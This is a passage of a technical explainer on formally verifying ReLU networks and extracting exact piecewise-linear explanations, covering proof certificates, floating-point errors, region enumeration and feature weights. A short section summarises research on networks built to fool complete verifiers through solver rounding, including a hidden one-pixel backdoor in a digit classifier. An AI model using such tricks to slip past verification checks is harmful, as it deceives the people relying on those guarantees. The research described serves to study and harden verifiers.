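Each row contradicts f ≥ 0, so it certifies that one linear system is infeasible. Every input in the region has one of these four activation patterns, so the certificates together prove the claim for the whole region.

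*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) stores such a proof as a tree. Each branching point splits on one unit, and each leaf holds a certificate for the constraints collected on the way down. The tree is finite because the network has finitely many units, and it can be much smaller than the full list of patterns. If the region were x1 ≤ 0.15, for example, switching the first unit on would force f ≤ −0.025 even with z2 fractional, so the solver could close that branch without splitting on the second unit.

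### Soundness and completeness

A verifier is sound if everything it reports as proved is true. It is complete if it settles every query with either a proof or a real counterexample. A verifier that uses an exact encoding and a correct solver is both sound and complete, provided the solver has enough time.

If the constraints also allow false input-output pairs, as in the GELU example, soundness is the only guarantee left. Soundness alone is little reason to use a method, since a program that always returns "unknown" is also sound.

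A query can end in a proof, a counterexample or a timeout. A timeout is not evidence for the claim, however long the solver searched. A user can confirm a counterexample by running the network once, but if the solver proves the claim and reports only "infeasible", the user has nothing to check. This matters because verifiers are complicated programs and, as Isac and colleagues point out, have bugs.

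### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

The proofs so far assume exact arithmetic. Computers normally use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits, so they round the result of each operation.

Even the example network can give the wrong class for this reason. At x1 = 0.625 and x2 = 0.6 both units are on, so the exact score is 2·0.625 − 1.25 = 0 and the class is negative. In standard double precision, a program that adds x1 and x2 before subtracting 1 computes a score of about 1.1 × 10^−16, which is positive. A program that subtracts 1 from x1 before adding x2 computes exactly 0. A proof about the formula can therefore be wrong about one of these programs even though both implement the formula.

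Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, searched for such failures in image classifiers trained to be robust. They dimmed each image until MIPVerify, Tjeng and colleagues' MILP verifier, could only just certify that no small perturbation would change its class. They then took the perturbed image with the smallest margin and made tiny random changes to it to try to make the running network change its answer. They tested 32 images from each of two datasets on five implementations of convolution, and in 82 of the 320 cases they found a misclassified image that the verifier had ruled out.

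The number of failures depended heavily on the implementation. A fast graphics-card algorithm called Winograd accounted for 32 of the 82 failures, while an ordinary matrix multiplication on the same card accounted for 8. The results show that someone looking for exceptions has a good chance of finding them, but 82 out of 320 is not an estimate of how often ordinary claims fail, because Jia and Rinard deliberately placed the images at the edge of what the verifier would certify.

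The solver can also be wrong about the exact network. Double precision keeps about 16 significant digits, so adding 1 to 10^17 gives 10^17, and subtracting 10^17 then leaves 0 instead of 1. Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, built a small network that includes this sum. The network adds the 1 last and gets the right answer, but a solver may process the terms in another order. They ran MIPVerify with three different solvers on 8,500 settings of the network's parameters. Every setting had a counterexample, but all three solvers reported every system infeasible.

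Weights that large would look suspicious to anyone inspecting the network, so Zombori and colleagues spread them over 20 or 50 extra layers. With 50 layers, a typical weight is only between 2 and 3. The solvers still missed the counterexample in every network except a few at the smallest setting. The same trick could hide a backdoor in a digit classifier, triggered by one bright pixel in the corner. Adding a very small perturbation to the weights defeats this attack, but Zombori and colleagues expect that others are possible.

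These were malicious networks, and most users of explanations aren't facing an attacker. Dethise and Canini call linear solvers sound and complete "to finite precision", 10^−8 in their case, and consider the errors negligible. That judgement is reasonable for a small network with moderate weights and scores well away from the decision boundary. But the tolerance applies to individual constraints, and later layers can magnify an error. Three layers that each multiply it by 100 would turn 10^−8 into 0.01. A tolerance on the constraints mainly causes false counterexamples, since the solver accepts points that slightly break them. Rounding in the solver's calculations is more dangerous because it can remove real solutions.

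Proving a margin helps with both ties and rounding. The claim "positive whenever x1 ≥ 0.625" fails only because of ties at x1 = 0.625. If the user moves the limit to 0.63, the Farkas sum gives a lower bound of 0.01 on the score. Computing the example's score takes five additions and subtractions, and in double precision their combined rounding error is below 10^−15, so the proof also holds for the running program. This argument needs the error bound. Jia and Rinard warn against verifying a slightly larger region and hoping that the difference absorbs the error, because a network's weights can make the error much larger than expected.

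Researchers are still working on the gap between the mathematical model and the software. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) applies automated software verification tools to the code that runs the network. Its example is SoftSign, an activation function that never decreases in exact arithmetic but sometimes does in 32-bit arithmetic. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) deals with certifying the robustness of networks that run in floating-point arithmetic. Tsao and Talbot, in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, still see a significant gap between verifiers' theoretical soundness and their implementations. An attacker can also exploit the choice of hardware or software by using a network that behaves well in full precision and switches classes only in one deployment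 environment.

### Exact arithmetic, safe rounding and checked proofs

One remedy is a solver that calculates with exact fractions. Every finite floating-point weight is a fraction, so the encoding can represent the stored network without rounding. Such a solver would prevent the failures that Zombori and colleagues produced. Jia and Rinard list three obstacles: exact solving may be too slow for networks, the program that computes the bounds must also be exact, and the result applies only to a network that also runs in exact arithmetic, which common deep learning libraries don't offer.

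Rounding safely takes less computation. The verifier rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so the true value always stays between them. If the bounds also allow for rounding in the running network, the proof covers the deployed program, but it then depends on how that program calculates. A proof for ordinary convolution may not cover Winograd convolution or a chip that uses 16-bit numbers, so Jia and Rinard ask developers of such verifiers to state which implementations their results cover.

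Changing the network can also eliminate rounding error. If all activations are multiples of one step size and all weights are multiples of another, every exact product is a multiple of a combined step, the two step sizes multiplied together. If the combined step is 0.01 and the rounding error is always below 0.001, rounding each result to the nearest multiple of 0.01 recovers the exact value. The verifier and the deployed network then compute the same values, but the network has to use coarser numbers.

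Another approach leaves the solver as it is and checks its proofs. Isac and colleagues use a version of Farkas' lemma for equations whose variables have lower and upper bounds. The solver supplies a multiplier for each equation. The checker adds up the multiplied equations and computes the largest value the left side can take within the bounds. In their example, the sum is −2·x1 + 2·x2 − b = 0, with x1 at least 2, x2 at most 1 and b at least 0. The left side can't exceed −2, so it can't equal 0.

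Such a check can succeed even when the multipliers are slightly wrong. Suppose that in the example network, with x1 = 0.9, the solver returned a multiplier of 1.001 instead of 1 for the first inequality. The x2 terms would no longer cancel, but the sum would still require 1.001·h1 + h2 to be at least 0.7999. The constraint f ≤ 0 and the bound h1 ≤ 1 require the same quantity to be at most 0.251, so the contradiction remains. A floating-point solver can therefore search for the multipliers, and a small program using exact fractions can check them.

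Isac and colleagues added proof production to Marabou, a widely used verifier, and tested it on 45 networks for aircraft collision avoidance. Marabou reported 113 queries infeasible, and the proofs had more than 1.46 million leaves in total. The proof checker rejected 77 leaves, spread over 16 queries. The researchers passed these leaves to cvc5, an SMT solver with more reliable arithmetic, which confirmed that all 77 were infeasible, taking under 20 seconds for each. Marabou's answers were therefore correct, even though parts of some proofs were wrong. Producing the proofs increased the running time by 5.7% on average, and checking them was usually much faster than solving the original query.

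Those proofs did not cover Marabou's preprocessing step, which simplifies the query before the search begins, so an error there could go unnoticed. Users also have to trust the program that checks the proofs. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) addresses this with a checker written in Imandra, a system for programming and proving theorems about programs. The size of the proofs is also a problem, and *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) tries to reduce it. *PICID* (2025) uses the proofs during the search to learn from one contradiction which other combinations of cases the solver can skip.

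A checked proof establishes that the constraints are infeasible, but not that they describe the deployed network, so users still need an exact implementation or a bound on the network's rounding error.

### Regions that contain impossible inputs

A region described by separate ranges usually includes inputs that never occur. If a loan model uses age and years of employment, a box with ages from 18 to 70 and employment from 0 to 50 years includes a 20-year-old who has worked for 40 years.

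A proved claim still holds for real applicants despite these inputs, because all real applicants are in the box. But these inputs can prevent the solver from proving a useful claim, because it may return the impossible applicant as a counterexample. The explanation then has to include more features or narrower ranges than real applicants would require. Marques-Silva therefore lists constraints on the inputs among the ways to make formal explanations more practical.

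Many such constraints are easy to add. "Employment is at most age minus 16" is linear, and MILP solvers can require a feature to be a whole number. If a feature is a category, the encoding can use a 0/1 variable for each option and require these variables to add up to 1. In the example network, the claim "positive whenever x1 ≥ 0.6" fails at (0.61, 0.5). If x2 never exceeds half of x1 in practice, we can add that as a constraint. Then x1 − x2 is at least 0.3, so h2 is at least 0.3, the score is at least 0.05, and the claim holds throughout the remaining region.

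The guarantee then covers only inputs that satisfy the added constraint, and the solver gives no warning when a real input violates it. A constraint that follows from what the features mean, such as the one on age and employment, is fairly safe. A constraint inferred from past data is riskier because it assumes that future inputs will resemble a finite sample.

Some requirements for realistic inputs cannot be written as a few linear constraints. Dethise and Canini suggest drawing the analysis region around data points, for example as their convex envelope. This excludes many inputs far from the data, but a convex region also contains every average of its points, and the average of two handwritten digits is often not a digit. How much this matters depends on the purpose of the explanation. A loan applicant has little use for a counterexample that no person could match, but an engineer worried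 about faulty sensors or deliberate manipulation may want the region to include unrealistic inputs.

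## Dividing a region into exact linear models

An infeasible constraint system settles one claim that the user has already written down. A user without a specific claim may prefer a list of the linear functions that the network follows in the analysis region and where each applies. If the list covers the whole region, it reproduces the network's score at every point there.

### Starting from one instance

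The first entry on such a list takes very little computation to produce. OpenBox, a method by Chu and colleagues, runs the network on an instance and uses the resulting activation pattern to compute a linear classifier and the polytope in which that classifier matches the network exactly. The classifier's weights explain the predicted class. The coefficients of the polytope's inequalities explain why this classifier applies to the instance rather than another.

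Instances with the same pattern share an explanation because they share a classifier and a polytope. LIME draws new samples for each instance and can give different weights to two instances in the same region. Chu and colleagues took 600 test images from each of two clothing datasets and compared the weights for each image with those for its nearest neighbour. With OpenBox, the two sets pointed in exactly the same direction for about half of the images. LIME's weights for neighbouring images were less similar throughout. But nearest neighbours can lie on opposite sides of a polytope face, where the weights change abruptly. In the example network, (0.60, 0.59) has weights 2 and 0, while (0.59, 0.60) has weights 1 and 1.

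OpenBox finds more regions by repeating the calculation for every training instance and storing each new pattern, so its running time is proportional to the number of instances. The stored classifiers are exact, but the list omits any region that contains no training instance. Chu and colleagues suggest adding a missing region when a new instance falls into it. This is enough to explain predictions the network has already made, but not to make statements about a whole analysis region.

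Barua, Ahmed and Begum (2026) also work from one input at a time in *Mechanistic Interpretability of ReLU Neural Networks Through Piecewise-Affine Mapping*. They think extracting every region is practical only for very small networks.

### Letting a solver find the patterns

Dethise and Canini use a MILP solver to find patterns, so they don't depend on data. The solver starts with the network's encoding and the constraints of the analysis region. The method then repeats six steps:

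1. Ask the solver for any solution and read the pattern from the indicator variables.
2. Compose the weights and biases layer by layer, with zeros for units that are off, to get the linear model for this pattern.
3. Turn each unit's state into an inequality on the features. The pre-activation must be at least 0 if the unit is on and at most 0 if it is off.
4. Combine these inequalities with those of the analysis region. The result is the validity region of the linear model from step 2.
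5. Remove inequalities that the others already imply.
6. Add a constraint that blocks this pattern, and return to step 1. Stop when the system is infeasible.

Steps 2 to 4 match the calculation in OpenBox. The method also works for other piecewise linear layers. A leaky ReLU that is off outputs a small multiple of its weighted sum instead of zero, and a max-pooling output takes the weighted sum for whichever value the solver selected.

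A single linear constraint can block a pattern. The constraint adds up 1 − z for every unit that is on in the pattern and z for every unit that is off, and requires the total to be at least 1. The total is the number of units whose state differs from the pattern, so the constraint excludes only that pattern.

For step 5, Dethise and Canini compute the corners of the polytope. This works well with two features but can require a great deal of computation with many. A box in 25 dimensions has only 50 faces, but it has more than 33 million corners. Testing each inequality with a linear program avoids this problem. The program looks for a point that violates the inequality but satisfies all the others. If there is none, the inequality is redundant.

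### Why the last infeasible system shows that the list is complete

If the solver reports infeasibility after K rounds, the K validity regions cover the whole analysis region. To see why, suppose some point in the analysis region lies in none of them. Running the network on that point gives a pattern and a set of values that satisfy the encoding. The pattern can't be one of the K blocked patterns, since the point would then satisfy that pattern's inequalities and lie in its validity region. The pattern therefore satisfies every blocking constraint, so the system has a solution, which contradicts the solver's report. The loop always ends because each round blocks one of finitely many patterns.

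If the user stops the loop early, every model on the list is still exact in its own validity region, but the list may not include every region. Dethise and Canini report that finding the patterns takes most of the time. Their examples took from seconds to a few minutes, and the time varied considerably between networks of similar size.

The proof assumes a correct encoding, but the method can still work despite some encoding errors because steps 2 to 4 use the network's weights, not the bounds in the MILP constraints. In the earlier example, a bound of −0.5 instead of −1 for the first unit cut off an eighth of the square. The solver would still find all four patterns, and the inequalities from step 3 would restore the missing inputs. A bound that is too tight makes the list incomplete only if it removes every input of some region. With few features, the user can check for this by comparing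 the total volume of the validity regions with the volume of the analysis region.

Without the sign conditions on h and s, every pattern would satisfy the remaining constraints, so the loop would run through all 2^N patterns. Step 4 would expose the impossible ones, because their inequalities have no solution, but for most networks the loop would take too long to finish.

### The example network in five solver calls

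For the example network on the whole square, a solver might return the patterns in this order:

| Call | First unit | Second unit | Corners of the validity region | Score | Blocking constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | on | on | (0.5, 0.5), (1, 0), (1, 1) | 2·x1 − 1.25 | z1 + z2 ≤ 1 |
| 2 | on | off | (0.5, 0.5), (0, 1), (1, 1) | x1 + x2 − 1.25 | z1 ≤ z2 |
| 3 | off | on | (0.5, 0.5), (0, 0), (1, 0) | x1 − x2 − 0.25 | z2 ≤ z1 |
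| 4 | off | off | (0.5, 0.5), (0, 0), (0, 1) | −0.25 | z1 + z2 ≥ 1 |
| 5 | | | infeasible | | |

In the first call, steps 3 and 4 produce six inequalities: x1 + x2 ≥ 1, x1 ≥ x2 and the four bounds of the square. Three of the bounds are redundant. For example, x2 ≤ 1 follows from x1 ≥ x2 and x1 ≤ 1. The remaining inequalities, x1 + x2 ≥ 1, x1 ≥ x2 and x1 ≤ 1, describe a triangle.

In the fifth call, the blocking constraints require z1 = z2 and z1 + z2 = 1. Only z1 = z2 = 0.5 satisfies both, but indicator variables must be 0 or 1, so the constraints have no solution. Each of the four triangles has an area of 0.25, so together they fill the square.

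### Points that belong to several regions

Dethise and Canini define their representation so that every input satisfies exactly one guard, which is the set of inequalities attached to one linear model. Their inequalities don't meet this condition, because a unit with a pre-activation of zero satisfies both "at least 0" and "at most 0". Neighbouring validity regions therefore both include the face between them. In the example, every point on the line x1 = x2 satisfies at least two guards, and (0.5, 0.5) satisfies all four.

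Coverage only requires each input to satisfy at least one guard, so regions can overlap on shared faces. The overlap doesn't make the score ambiguous, because the linear models agree on those faces. All four formulas give −0.25 at (0.5, 0.5), for example. But the weights there are 2 and 0, 1 and 1, 1 and −1, or 0 and 0, depending on the region. A user who wants one explanation per input therefore needs a rule for ties, such as counting a unit as off when its pre-activation is zero. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) instead allows the overlap by treating such a unit as both on and off.

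Closed inequalities can also produce regions with no volume. Suppose the analysis region is the quarter of the square with x1 ≥ 0.5 and x2 ≤ 0.5. The second unit can be off only if x1 ≤ x2, and the only such point is (0.5, 0.5). The solver would still return four patterns, two describing triangles that together fill the quarter and two describing this single point.

Users can delete regions without volume if the analysis region has volume. The remaining regions are closed and finite in number, so they still cover every point. A linear program can usually determine whether a region has volume by looking for a point that strictly satisfies all of the region's inequalities. If the user has fixed some features, the program must first substitute their values, or every region will appear to have no volume.

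In *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) describe a way to test any pattern in polynomial time. They first compute the dimension of the closed polytope with a series of linear programs, then maximize the pre-activation of each unit that is supposed to be on. If the maximum for a unit is zero, no input turns that unit strictly on while matching the rest of the pattern.

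Layers without biases can cause a larger problem. If every first-layer unit is off in some region and the second layer has no biases, every second-layer pre-activation is zero throughout that region. The solver then accepts either value for each second-layer indicator. With 20 units in that layer, it would return the same region and linear model about a million times. To prevent this, the blocking constraint can leave out any unit whose pre-activation is zero everywhere in the region.

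Regions without volume are also fragile. In the quarter square, lowering the second unit's bias by 0.01 turns the point at (0.5, 0.5) into a tiny triangle where both units are off, and raising it by 0.01 removes that pattern. Patterns on regions with volume are more stable. Finkel, Fu and Wu (2026), in *Canonical activation patterns and ReLU pattern varieties*, proved that for almost all weights, sufficiently small changes leave the set of these patterns unchanged. A user who rounds the weights slightly could therefore expect the same patterns, with somewhat different formulas and faces. But the theorem covers only networks without biases and doesn't say how small the changes must be, so the user would still have to enumerate the patterns again to be sure.

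### Walking from one region to the next

Another family of algorithms starts in one region and crosses its faces into neighboring regions. Xu, Vaughan and colleagues (2021), in *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks*, keep a queue of patterns that begins with the pattern of a single point. For a network with one hidden layer, their algorithm takes the first pattern in the queue and flips one unit at a time. A flipped pattern joins the end of the queue if it is new and a linear program shows that its inequalities have a solution. The search stops when the queue is empty.

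In the example network, a search from (0.9, 0.5) starts with both units on. Flipping either unit leads to a different neighbouring triangle, and then flipping the other leads to the triangle with both units off. The search therefore tests three new patterns, each with a linear program, while the solver loop needs five MILP calls.

The walk finds every region because the analysis region is convex, so a straight line from the starting point to any other point stays inside it and passes through finitely many linear regions. Crossing a face usually flips one unit, and the algorithm tries every flip.

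In deeper networks, when a first-layer unit changes state, the second layer's pre-activations follow new formulas, so the old inequalities no longer apply. Xu and colleagues therefore search the regions of the first layer and, within each one, the regions of the second layer. Before each search, they check which units can change state there and flip only those. One of their example networks has two inputs and hidden layers of 10 and 5 units. In the square from −1 to 1, it has 20 first-layer regions and 41 regions in total, although 15 units have 32,768 possible on/off patterns. A smaller box inside the square contained only six regions.

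*Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (Gaines and Bi, 2026) describes an algorithm that moves directly from one final region to the next and recomputes all the inequalities after each step. To check whether an inequality forms a face, the algorithm relaxes it slightly and solves a linear program to see whether the region then extends past the old limit. The paper also proves that for almost all weights, a region has at most 2d neighbours on average, where d is the number of inputs, for any width and depth. The algorithm still has to test every unit to find these neighbours. With 8 inputs and 128 units, it solves about 128 linear programs per region to find, on average, at most 16 neighbours.

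The exceptions to "almost all weights" can matter in practice. Some networks contain pairs such as ReLU(x1 − x2) and ReLU(x2 − x1), which together carry a value through a ReLU layer unchanged. Crossing the line x1 = x2 flips both units at once. Relaxing either inequality alone has no effect, because the other still bounds the region at the same line, so the walk of Gaines and Bi would stop there. The search of Xu and colleagues would get across, because flipping one unit leaves the line itself, a region without volume, as a valid solution, and flipping the second unit leads to the other side.

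The walks use linear programs, which are much easier to solve than the MILPs that the solver loop uses. But the solver loop can handle non-convex analysis regions. For example, if a feature must be a whole number, the analysis region consists of separate slices, and a walk that stays inside the region can't get from one slice to the next. A user could ignore the whole-number restriction during the walk and discard unsuitable regions later, but would then have to visit more regions.

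### Cutting the region layer by layer

A third approach divides the whole analysis region layer by layer. The first layer splits the region with straight cuts. Within each piece, the second layer's pre-activations are linear, so its cuts are straight too, and the process continues to the last layer. Xu and colleagues object that this gives no usable results until the last layer is processed, whereas a walk produces finished regions from the start.

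A computer can process each piece independently. *Parallel Algorithms for Exact Enumeration of Deep Neural Network Activation Regions* (2024) enumerates the regions exactly in parallel, and *Hyperlyve* (2026) combines parallel enumeration with a method for certifying the stability of dynamical systems. *Computing Linear Regions in Neural Networks with Skip Connections* (2025) constructs the region for any assignment of on and off states without an input point. It finds all regions by going through the assignments.

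### How many regions to expect

Geometry often rules out most of the 2^N possible patterns of a network with N units. In a network with one hidden layer, each unit changes state along a hyperplane, which is a line when there are two features. N hyperplanes divide a d-dimensional space into at most

1 + N + C(N, 2) + ... + C(N, d)

regions, where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the N units. The example network has N = 2 and d = 2, so the bound is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. With 20 units and two features it is 211, compared with more than a million possible patterns.

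Each further layer can cut every existing region into at most this many pieces, so multiplying the layers' bounds gives a bound on the number of regions in a deep network. Along a straight line, where d = 1, this bound is the product of (width + 1) over the layers. *Expressivity Saturation* (2026) uses it to check its exact counts.

Gaines and Bi enumerated all the regions of small networks that they had trained to separate three clusters of points. The following figures are for four inputs and 16 units per layer, and the last column gives their average counts:

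| Hidden layers | Possible patterns | Product bound | Regions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65,536 | 2,517 | 2,517 |
| 2 | 4.3 billion | 6.3 million | 42,243 |
| 3 | 280 trillion | 16 billion | 223,000 |
| 4 | 1.8 × 10^19 | 40 trillion | 624,000 |

The product bound is exact for one layer but far too high for four. It is calculated as if every unit in a layer cuts every region the earlier layers have made, but most units miss most regions. Even so, 624,000 linear models are far too many for a person to read. With five inputs instead of four, the average for four layers rose to about 5 million.

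Gaines and Bi could not finish the enumeration for a house-price network with only eight inputs and 128 units, and stopped after 8 million regions. They then sampled 10,000 training points and computed the region of any point the search had missed, much as OpenBox would. For a handwritten-digit classifier, they found every region, but only for the last three layers, starting from five internal values, so the resulting linear models have weights for those values and not for pixels.

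Data points produce even fewer patterns. Chu and colleagues trained a network with two inputs and 22 ReLU units on 20,000 points, which produced 266 of about 4.2 million possible patterns. The product bound for this network's layers of 4, 16 and 2 units is 11 × 137 × 4 = 6,028, so the total number of patterns that inputs can produce is between 266 and 6,028.

The bound doesn't help when there are more features than units. One of their image classifiers has 784 inputs and hidden layers of 8 and 2 units. If the weight vectors of the eight units in the first hidden layer are linearly independent, all 256 combinations of those units' states occur somewhere in the unrestricted input space. The 8,000 training images produced only 78 patterns for the whole network, but that count doesn't limit which patterns other inputs can produce.

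Training can reduce the number of patterns that the data reach. When Chu and colleagues required the weights to be non-negative and mostly zero, the count for this classifier fell from 78 to 3, and its test accuracy stayed at 99.9%. On a second pair of clothing classes, the count fell only from 23 to 18.

Choosing a smaller analysis region is usually easier than retraining. If the user fixes all but two features, d is 2 in the bound, however many inputs the network has. For four layers of 16 units, this reduces the product bound from 40 trillion to about 350 million. The actual number of regions in a small box can be much lower.

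### Patterns and distinct linear functions

Stargalla and colleagues found six definitions of "linear region" in the literature and showed that they can give different counts for the same network. One of their example networks, with two inputs and six units, has seven activation patterns if a pre-activation of zero counts as off. Only five of those patterns cover regions with area, and the network computes three different linear functions.

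Merging regions with the same linear function shortens the list of regions in an explanation, but one set of linear inequalities can't describe a merged region that isn't convex. The user then chooses between a longer list of simple regions and a shorter list of complicated ones.

### Why counting regions is hard

Complexity theory studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the length of its input. The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that an algorithm can answer in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is at most a constant times a fixed power of the input length. NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. For example, whether some assignment of true and false values satisfies a logical formula is an NP question, and a satisfying assignment is the certificate. #P contains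 the corresponding counting problems, such as how many assignments satisfy the formula.

A problem is hard for a class if a fast algorithm for it would yield fast algorithms for every problem in the class. Most researchers believe that NP-hard and #P-hard problems have no polynomial-time algorithms.

Stargalla and colleagues proved that counting regions is #P-hard even for networks with one hidden layer, under all six definitions. Their proof starts from an older result that it is #P-hard to count the cells that a set of hyperplanes cuts space into. They build a network that has one unit per hyperplane and sums the units' outputs. Each cell then has its own activation pattern and its own linear function, so a fast method for counting the network's regions would also count the cells.

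Deciding whether a network's function has more than one linear piece is NP-hard even with two hidden layers. Stargalla and colleagues prove this by turning a logical formula into a network with one input per variable. The first layer computes two kinds of penalty. One is zero only if every input is exactly 0 or 1, and the other is positive near any assignment that violates part of the formula. The second layer's single unit outputs a small positive number minus the penalties, or zero if the result is negative. The output is therefore positive near each satisfying assignment and zero everywhere else. If the formula has no satisfying assignment, the network outputs zero for every input, so its function has only one linear piece.

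The first layer of the same network divides the input space into many regions even if the output is always zero. An enumeration would then return a long list of patterns whose linear models are all zero, which can hide the simple fact that the network always outputs zero. Deciding whether a network has more than one pattern is easy by comparison, since it does whenever at least one first-layer unit has a nonzero weight.

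Approximate counting is also hard in general. Stargalla and colleagues proved that, for networks with n inputs and three or more hidden layers, estimating the number of linear pieces to within a factor smaller than 2^n + 1 is NP-hard. They leave open whether a good approximation is possible for networks with one hidden layer. An algorithm can count patterns using little memory by testing all 2^N patterns one after another and keeping only a running total, but this takes exponential time.

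A complete list of regions also gives their count, so enumeration is at least as hard as counting in the worst case. But these results concern the hardest networks, and the work per region often better predicts the running time for a particular network. A walk between regions solves at most one linear program per unit for each region it visits, so a network with few regions takes little time even if it has many possible patterns. The solver loop has no such bound, because a single MILP call can take exponential time, including the last one, which must prove that no pattern remains.

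## Feature weights and output maps that hold over a region

An exact list of linear models reproduces the network, but the models' raw coefficients are hard to compare across features. Suppose that in a loan model each extra euro of income adds 0.00002 to the score and each extra year of age adds 0.01. Age has the larger coefficient only because a year is a much bigger step than a euro. If incomes run from 0 to 100,000 euros and ages from 18 to 70, income can change the linear model's score by 2, while age can change it by only 0.52.

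### Making coefficients comparable

Dethise and Canini turn this calculation into a definition. If a feature has coefficient w and ranges from a to b, its weight is w·(b − a). This is the coefficient the feature would have if it were rescaled to run from 0 to 1, with the leftover constant w·a moved into the bias. They want the weights to rank features by how much the output changes as each feature crosses its expected range. Ranking features by importance requires comparing absolute values, since a weight of −3 means a bigger effect than a weight of 1.

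The criterion holds for the linear model but not always for the network, because moving a feature across its whole range usually takes the input outside the validity region. In the example network, x1 has a weight of 2 at (0.9, 0.5). Moving x1 from 0 to 1 with x2 at 0.5 raises the true score from −0.25 to 0.75, a change of 1 rather than the 2 implied by the weight.

When a feature's range is unknown, Dethise and Canini estimate it from samples. They argue that the mean of enough samples follows a normal distribution with the feature's standard deviation σ, so it lies within kσ of the true mean with very high probability if k is at least 3. They treat this interval, which is 2kσ wide, as the feature's range, so each weight w becomes w·2kσ. Since 2k is the same for every feature, they drop it and use w·σ.

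The argument doesn't support the conclusion. The mean of n samples has standard deviation σ/√n, so with 10,000 samples it almost always lies within 0.03σ of the true mean. More importantly, the distribution of the mean doesn't show how far individual values spread. Chebyshev's inequality guarantees only that at least 8/9 of individual values lie within 3σ of the mean, whatever the distribution.

The weight w·σ is the change in the linear model's score when the feature moves by one standard deviation. Statisticians use such standardised coefficients in ordinary regression. Weights based on the range can rank features differently from weights based on the standard deviation. For example, a yes/no feature that is "yes" for 1% of people and has a coefficient of 2 has a range weight of 2, while a feature spread evenly over [0, 1] with a coefficient of 1 has a range weight of 1. Their standard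 deviation weights are about 0.20 and 0.29, which reverses the order. The range is the better choice for a user who wants to know what matters for the rare group.

### A weight is a gradient

Inside one validity region, the coefficients are the gradient of the score, which any deep learning library can compute for a given input in one backward pass. Beyond this gradient, the solver provides the region where the coefficients apply and the coefficients in neighboring regions.

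In the example network, x2 has a weight of 0 at (0.9, 0.5), but it appears in both inequalities that separate the region around this point from its neighbours. With x1 at 0.9, the weight stays at 0 only while x2 is between 0.1 and 0.9. It is −1 when x2 is below 0.1 and 1 when x2 is above 0.9.

Weights can be even more misleading for a yes/no feature r, coded as 0 or 1. The expression 5·ReLU(r − 0.4) − 5·ReLU(r − 0.6) equals 0 at r = 0 and 1 at r = 1, and its slope is 0 at both values. In a network whose score depends on r only through this expression, r has a weight of exactly 0 for every real person, even though changing r from 0 to 1 raises the score by 1 point. If the analysis region includes all values of r from 0 to 1, the list of regions will contain the steep piece between 0.4 and 0.6. Comparing the outputs at r = 0 and r = 1 is simpler and avoids intermediate values that no real person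 has.

### Asking about one output

A classifier has one score per class, and a user often wants only the regions where a particular class wins. Dethise and Canini add 0/1 variables to the encoding for this:

r(a,b) = 1 exactly when (score of a) ≥ (score of b)

R(a) = 1 exactly when r(a,1) + r(a,2) + ... + r(a,n) = n

With n classes, R(a) is 1 when class a scores at least as high as every other class. The method then blocks pairs of an activation pattern and a winning class instead of patterns alone, so the solver returns each pair once. The validity region gets n − 1 further inequalities, which require a to score at least as high as each other class. Because r(a,b) = 0 represents a strict inequality, an implementation must use a small tolerance or let the variable take either value at a tie. Allowing either value adds only regions with zero volume.

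Their second query asks which features favour the winner over the runner-up. It needs one more variable:

R′(b) = 1 exactly when r(b,1) + r(b,2) + ... + r(b,n) = n − 1

The method now blocks triples of pattern, winner and runner-up, and computes the weights from the winner's score minus the runner-up's. A positive weight means that raising the feature increases this difference.

For classifiers, weights for the difference between two class scores are usually better than weights for a single score. Adding 5·x1 to every class score changes no prediction or softmax probability, but it adds 5 to the weight of x1 for every class. Weights for a single score therefore depend partly on terms that don't affect the classifier's behaviour. The added term cancels when one score is subtracted from another.

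### A map of a video player's choices

The largest case study examines Pensieve, a network that picks the bitrate for the next piece of a streamed video. Its 25 inputs are the previous bitrate, eight measurements each of throughput and latency, the seconds of video in the buffer, the number of pieces left, and the sizes of the next piece at six bitrates. The network has a convolutional layer with 768 units, a fully connected layer with 128, and one output for each of the six bitrates, which range from 300 to 4,300 Kbps.

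Dethise and Canini fixed all the features except buffer and throughput at their dataset averages and ran the first query on this two-dimensional slice. The map has three areas, where the network picks 300, 750 or 1,850 Kbps. The chosen bitrate never falls as the buffer or the throughput grows, as an engineer would hope. But the network jumps from 750 to 1,850 Kbps, and the query proves that no input in the slice leads it to choose 1,200, which sampling could only have suggested.

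The result covers only this slice, and the network may well choose 1,200 Kbps with other latencies or piece sizes. The slice may not contain a realistic input, because the average of the previous bitrates is unlikely to equal one of the six bitrates that the player can use. A single slice can also give a poor idea of the others. In the example network, the boundary of the positive class is at x1 = 0.625 when x2 = 0.5, but at x1 = 0.25 when x2 = 0 or x2 = 1.

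To check whether the network ever chooses the 1,200 Kbps bitrate, a user can leave all 25 features free within their ranges and search for any solution with R = 1 for that output. If the system is infeasible, the network never chooses that bitrate for inputs in those ranges. This takes a single solver call, but a much harder one, because far more units can switch. The answer doesn't require a plot, so it is easy to read regardless of the number of dimensions.

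### Weights compared with a known function

To test whether weights reveal what a network has learned, Dethise and Canini trained one on a function they had written themselves. It has five inputs between 0 and 1 and follows a different formula in each quadrant of x1 and x2:

| | x1 below 0.5 | x1 at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| x2 at least 0.5 | x5 | (x2 + x3 + x4)/3 |
| x2 below 0.5 | \|cos(π·(x1 + x3))\| | (e^(x2·x4) − 1)/(e − 1) |

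The network had two hidden layers of 32 units. They fixed x3, x4 and x5 at 0.5, extracted every linear model over the full range of x1 and x2, and ranked the five features in each region. They reasoned that if the network had learned the function perfectly, the features in a quadrant's formula would rank highest there. They mostly did, but in several subregions an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one. They concluded that the network had not matched the target function in those subregions.

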